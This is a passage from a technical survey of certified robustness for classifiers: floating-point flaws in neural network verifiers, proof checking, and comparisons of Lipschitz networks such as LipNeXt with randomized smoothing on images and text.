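An earlier version of their paper also reported attacks on smoothing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these attacks. They objected that a vote over noisy copies of an image can change by chance, especially when a search covers many images.

Solver-based verifiers are also vulnerable. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They took images that two trained networks classified robustly and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove that the prediction stayed constant. Then they searched for a counterexample near the point where the margin was smallest.

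The experiment covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, 320 cases in all. It found an image that refuted the proof in 82 of them. The number depended heavily on how the computer ran the network. One fast method on a graphics processor accounted for 32 of the 82, while another on the same processor accounted for only 8. The darkened images were chosen to be borderline, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often false proofs occur in ordinary use.

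Rounding can also produce much larger errors. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ equals zero if the computer works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to affect 10²⁰. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the answer is 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) constructs a classifier of handwritten digits that depends on such a sum. The verifier MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, when the true figure was 100%.

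Slightly reducing the reported radius does not reliably prevent false certificates. Jia and Rinard note that an unsound verifier gives no bound on its own error, so nobody knows how much to subtract. Jin and colleagues found attacks that still worked after they reduced the radius by 0.1.

### Careful rounding and its cost

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each result, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact value always lies between them. Reporting the lower limit of the radius then prevents overestimates caused by floating-point rounding.

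A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network itself rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a verifier that computes Lipschitz certificates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but none at the usual radii. After Murray changed the networks to enlarge their rounding errors, a search refuted certificates at the usual radii for 0.25% to 7.9% of the certified test images. The verifier could not detect the difference because the changed networks behaved almost like the originals in exact arithmetic.

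Murray's replacement adds two allowances for rounding in the network, one for how far it can move the scores at x and one for how far it can move them at any other input in the ball. It issues a certificate only if the margin exceeds the sum of both allowances and the largest change the Lipschitz bound permits. The allowances grow from layer to layer, because each layer adds new errors and can magnify earlier ones. Before deployment, users can reduce the allowances by running the network once at higher precision and measuring some of the errors and layer outputs.

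| Dataset | l2 radius | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding in the network | With full allowances | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The new verifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and takes a few milliseconds per image. The large drop on CIFAR-10 comes from certificates that the verifier can no longer prove, though most may still be true. The verifier certified nothing for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, which has about three significant decimal digits.

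Floating-point errors are easier to fix in randomized smoothing than in deterministic verification. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with rounding errors, so only the noise must be handled exactly. A deterministic verifier has to account for rounding throughout the network.

Another approach is to analyze the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 tasks, running out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo issued between 10 and 27 false proofs, depending on how it modeled mathematical functions.

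### Checking proofs

A verifier can also record its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Suppose a counterexample would need two values s and t with s ≤ 3, t ≤ 4 and s + t ≥ 8. Adding the first two inequalities gives s + t ≤ 7, so no counterexample exists. The verifier only has to record which inequalities to add and what to multiply each one by. For a branch-and-bound proof, it does this for every branch. The checker repeats the multiplication and addition, which is far easier than finding the proof.

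These records can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) presents methods for removing intermediate results that the final proof does not need. On average, the best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into Marabou, a well-known verifier, uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes recording the multipliers as fractions so that a checker can use exact arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural network proofs that has itself been formally proved correct. It also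 warns that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of checkable proofs.

An exact proof checker catches bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. But a proof about a network that computes exactly does not cover rounding in the deployed network, so a user may need both a proof checker and a rounding allowance like Murray's.

False proofs are hard to notice without such checks. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) explains that competition benchmarks often lack known correct answers, so a false proof can pass unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Counts of incorrect answers, such as those of Ladner and colleagues, may therefore be too low. Running the same verifier again is unlikely to help, because a deterministic program tends to repeat its mistakes. A deterministic verifier draws no random samples, but its software can still contain errors.

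## Lipschitz networks and smoothing compared on ImageNet

In 2019, there was no deterministic method to compare with smoothing on full-size ImageNet photographs, so Cohen and colleagues made the comparison on smaller images. By 2026, Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters produced deterministic certificates on ImageNet. At the same radii, the networks certify fewer photographs than the smoothed classifiers of 2019.

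### The 2019 comparison on small images

The strongest deterministic method in the 2019 comparison came from Eric Wong and colleagues (2018), who trained networks on CIFAR-10 and proved lower bounds on their margins. Cohen and colleagues took Wong's three released l2 networks and searched for the largest radius the method could certify on each image. They plotted the results beside those of two smoothed classifiers, one with the same small architecture as Wong's largest released network and one with a larger architecture. The larger smoothed classifier certified more images than Wong's networks at every radius, and the smaller one did so at all but the smallest radii.

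Networks with the same architecture are the same size, but these were still trained differently. Wong's group had reported that their training typically regularized networks so heavily that many weights became exactly zero. The base classifier for smoothing only has to classify noisy images well, so its training can use the whole network. The comparison is therefore evidence of how each kind of training affects a network, but it does not show that sampling gives tighter certificates than proof.

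The radii in that graph also use an unusual scale. Wong's networks took pixel values divided by 0.225, so a distance of 1 in the graph is 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. One of the three networks was trained for a radius of 0.628, which is 36/255 (about 0.141) on the 0–1 scale. Researchers still commonly test Lipschitz networks at that radius.

### How LipNeXt keeps its Lipschitz bound at 1

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest of the new networks. The network's weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Such a matrix preserves the distance between any two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and a hundred of them applied in sequence also have a constant of 1. A matrix that halved every distance would also satisfy a bound of 1, but it would halve the margins too, which would needlessly shrink the certificate.

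An ordinary training step would make the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Many earlier Lipschitz networks avoid this by recomputing the weights from free parameters with a formula that takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a matrix A whose transpose is −A. In two dimensions, A is determined by a single angle θ, and the exponential of A is a rotation by θ.

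Computing the exponential exactly is slow for large matrices, so LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 for very small steps and adds terms for larger ones. For a two-dimensional rotation by θ radians, the short formula multiplies every vector's length by about 1 + θ⁴/8, an increase of about one part in ten million when θ = 0.03. These errors build up over many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

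The network also has to combine information from neighboring parts of the image, which most image classifiers do with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the channel and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and leaves the rest in place. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the resulting numbers, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

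As with other Lipschitz networks, a single run then gives the margin and, from it, the certified radius.

### LipNeXt's results

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. The 57.0% and 22.4% in the last row of the table therefore come from different networks. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack, network for 0.141 | Certified at 0.141 | Accuracy without attack, network for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
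|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | Not given | Not given |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | Not given | Not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The claimed improvement is 3 points at radius 0.141 and 8 points at radius 1.0. But at 0.141, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with extra images from a diffusion model, although LipNeXt used no such images. At 1.0, the table compares LipNeXt only with LiResNet, which has about one fortieth as many parameters. The clearest advance is in ordinary accuracy at 1.0, which more than doubled.

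Certified accuracy rises slowly with model size. Going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.0. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, added three to four points.

### Matched radii

The smoothed classifiers in the next table all use ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million parameters. The certified accuracy for σ = 0.25 at radius 0.141 is a range because Cohen and colleagues give figures only for radii 0 and 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the value at 0.141 must lie between those two figures.

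| Radius | Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Runs of the network per image | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 | None |
| 0.141 | Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% to 67% | 100,100 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | None |
| 1.0 | Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 | 0.001 |
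| 1.0 | Smoothed, σ = 1.0 | 44% | 33% | 100,100 | 0.001 |

At radius 1.0, the better smoothed classifier leads LipNeXt by 14.6 points. The smoothed classifier's 37% was measured on only 500 photographs, but the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, too small for chance to explain the lead. If every doubling of LipNeXt's size kept adding 1.3 points, it would need about eleven more doublings to close the gap. With σ = 1.0, smoothing also certifies 12% of the photographs at radius 3.0.

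These smoothing figures are from 2019 and are not the best available. In the November 2026 comparison published with ProxC, ordinary smoothing reached 56.08% at radius 0.14 with 2,000 runs per image. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion denoisers, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, have improved smoothing further. The program adds the usual Gaussian noise to copies of the image, cleans up each copy with the denoiser and passes the result to a classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including one that starts with a denoiser. The classifier no longer has to recognize very noisy images, but every copy must pass through two networks.

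On CIFAR-10, unlike on ImageNet, a Lipschitz network can certify more images than a smoothed classifier. A LipNeXt trained with generated images certified 68.6% of the test images at radius 0.282, while the best smoothed classifier of 2019 certified 61% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.25. Without generated images, the best LipNeXt certified 59.2% at 0.282. The generated images, which the 2019 classifiers did not have, may therefore account for the whole lead.

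LipNeXt's great advantage over smoothing is speed. Smoothing takes 110 seconds per image on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used, so certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days. Hu and colleagues report neither LipNeXt's certification time nor the number of ImageNet images they tested, but LipNeXt needs only one run per image, which makes certifying the full set practical. Comparing the number of runs overstates the difference somewhat, because the larger LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and each of its runs takes far more computation.

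LipNeXt also returns a class for every image. A smoothed classifier sometimes abstains, as in the earlier tests of PREDICT. Abstentions count as failures in the certified accuracies above.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Both methods rely on a Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns some class on noisy copies of x, and let G = Φ⁻¹(p). In 2019, two research groups proved that G is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. Moving x by a distance r therefore changes G by at most r/σ.

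Brau and colleagues use this to derive the smoothing radius as one would for a Lipschitz network. Moving the image by r lowers the leading class's G and raises the runner-up's by at most r/σ each, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r/σ. The leader stays ahead as long as r is less than σ/2 times the gap at x, which is the radius in Cohen's theorem. At every distance, the bound also gives the same lower limit on the leading class's probability as the worst-case flat boundary.

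To certify a prediction, both a Lipschitz network and a smoothed classifier need a limit on how fast the scores change and the gap between the top two scores. In a Lipschitz network, the limit is difficult to achieve and the network has to be designed around it, but a single run gives the gap. Smoothing provides the limit automatically through the added noise, even if the original network has a very large Lipschitz constant. The gap is harder to obtain with smoothing because it depends on probabilities that a program can only estimate.

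### Whether a failure probability of 0.001 is acceptable

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees "must be absolute". They add that reducing the error rate requires many more noisy copies, and that smoothing is already too slow.

How serious a given α is depends on the number of images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day. If a system certified all of them with α = 0.001, the guarantee would allow about 2,600 false certificates a day on average. With α = 10⁻¹², it would allow roughly one every thousand years. By the approximation used earlier for test sets, this takes only about five times as many copies as α = 0.001, so the claim that a lower error rate requires too much computation is weak. The objection to the computation needed at the start is much stronger,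 since no system could spend 110 seconds on each picture when 30 arrive every second.

If the aim is to protect as many images as possible, the difference in certified accuracy also matters more than a small α. Of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, LipNeXt would certify about 224 correctly at radius 1.0. The smoothed classifier would certify about 370, and on average at most one of the 1,000 would receive a false certificate. However small α is, the smoothing certificate cannot be used by someone who needs a strict proof about one particular image, for example as a step in a larger formal proof.

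Deterministic certificates are absolute only if the software and arithmetic are correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, another Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for nearly all of them.

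The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. LiResNet uses this method during training. LipNeXt avoids it but trains in a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, and Hu and colleagues describe no allowance for rounding in their certificates. LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, but that does not justify calling them absolute.

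Defenders of smoothing can also reply that deterministic methods restrict the network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that Lipschitz networks lose accuracy on ordinary images and cannot use standard pretrained classifiers. They also write that smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of runs for each prediction, which rules out real-time use.

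In principle, the restriction is mild. For any two-class classifier, the distance to the boundary between the classes, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score that gives the same predictions. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value at each point is the exact radius. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that certain Lipschitz networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function, though they know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

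Training a network to find such a function is the hard part, so the reply is right about current practice. On ImageNet, a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters is still less accurate, with and without an attack, than a smoothed network with 25 million. But this is a weakness of existing designs and training methods, and later networks may overcome it.

### A check on text

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows the same trade-off in a comparison on text classifiers. Its method, LipsLev, certifies predictions against changes to individual characters. These changes are measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. LipsLev limits how much a single edit can change the margin, so it can certify a prediction with one run of the network. If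 the limit is 1 and the margin is 2.7, two edits cannot change the prediction.

They compared it with RS-Del, a smoothing method by Huang and colleagues (2023) that randomly deletes characters from copies of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise. They set the probability of deleting each character to 0.9. An edit has no effect on copies where the affected character is deleted, so one edit can change the probability of any class by at most 0.1, and two edits by at most 0.19. A leading class with a probability above 0.6 therefore keeps its majority after any single edit.

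The RS-Del tests used 1,000 copies of each text for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, with α = 0.05. The table shows results for networks that measure internal distances with the l2 norm. AG-News contains news articles sorted by topic, SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, and the Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits | Time per text |
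|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | LipsLev | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.01 s |
| AG-News | RS-Del | 48.2% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.7 s |
| SST-2 | LipsLev | 70.0% | 14.6% | 0.7% | 0.005 s |
| SST-2 | RS-Del | 59.2% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 0.9 s |
| Fake-News | LipsLev | 98.0% | 87.3% | 71.3% | 0.01 s |
| Fake-News | RS-Del | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 2.2 s |

LipsLev is hundreds of times faster than RS-Del on AG-News and Fake-News and certifies more texts there, while RS-Del certifies more on SST-2. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, RS-Del certified 33.7% of the texts for one edit, but the standard deviation across training runs was 27 percentage points, which is too large to draw a conclusion from.

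The choice of networks favors LipsLev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran both methods on networks trained for LipsLev, and they do not mention training them on text with missing characters. With 90% of the characters deleted, a 240-character news item shrinks to about 24, so it is not surprising that such a network often fails. The same problem affected the segmentation test of SegCertify on a Lipschitz network.

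RS-Del could instead have used an unrestricted network. On an SST-2 validation set, the same architecture reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, compared with 63% to 67% under the Lipschitz limit. The comparison shows that LipsLev is a good choice for a network already built for it, but not how well RS-Del would work with a network trained for deletions.

### What a fair comparison must report

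A reader needs the following information to interpret a comparison between the two kinds of certificate:

- The function that each certificate covers, and whether the deployed program runs that function.
- The norm, the radius and the scale of the input values. Without the scale, a reader could misread the radii in the 2019 graph by a factor of more than four.
- Accuracy without attack for the same network that produced each certified accuracy, and whether each radius has its own network.
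- The number of test images and how the researchers chose them.
- For smoothing, σ, α, the number of noisy copies and the share of abstentions.
- The time for certification and for ordinary prediction, on named hardware. Counts of runs are a poor substitute when the networks differ greatly in size.
- The size of each network and any additional training data.
- For deterministic methods, how the program handles rounding.

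Even with all these details, certified accuracy ranks complete systems. A system's score depends on how accurate the classifier is, how far an input must move before the prediction changes, and how much of that distance the verification method can certify. A better verification method improves only the last, while better training can improve all three.

In an extreme case from the SST-2 experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network with a strong penalty on its Lipschitz constant. The network learned almost nothing and gave almost every text the same class. Its certified accuracy for one edit was still 55.7% on the validation set, exactly the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. That is more than twice RS-Del's 22.4% on the test set.

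Researchers comparing verification methods have to apply them to the same function and, ideally, know the correct answer. For a single edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could find the correct answer by trying every possible change, up to 85,686 per text on AG-News. They also tested interval bound propagation on the same networks.

| Networks | Correct and robust to every single edit | Certified by LipsLev | Certified by interval bound propagation |
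|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, l2 norm | 62.1% | 38.8% | 29.1% |
| IMDB, l∞ norm | 67.4% | 31.4% | 61.5% |

Here the differences in each row come only from the verification methods, and which method does better depends on the network. LipsLev misses fewer robust texts on AG-News, but interval bound propagation misses far fewer on IMDB.

This kind of test cannot be applied directly to smoothing, because smoothing replaces the network with a different classifier. No one can calculate the exact robust accuracy of a large ImageNet classifier either, but attacks on the certified function give an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A better certificate for the same classifier could therefore raise certified accuracy at most to the accuracy measured under attack.
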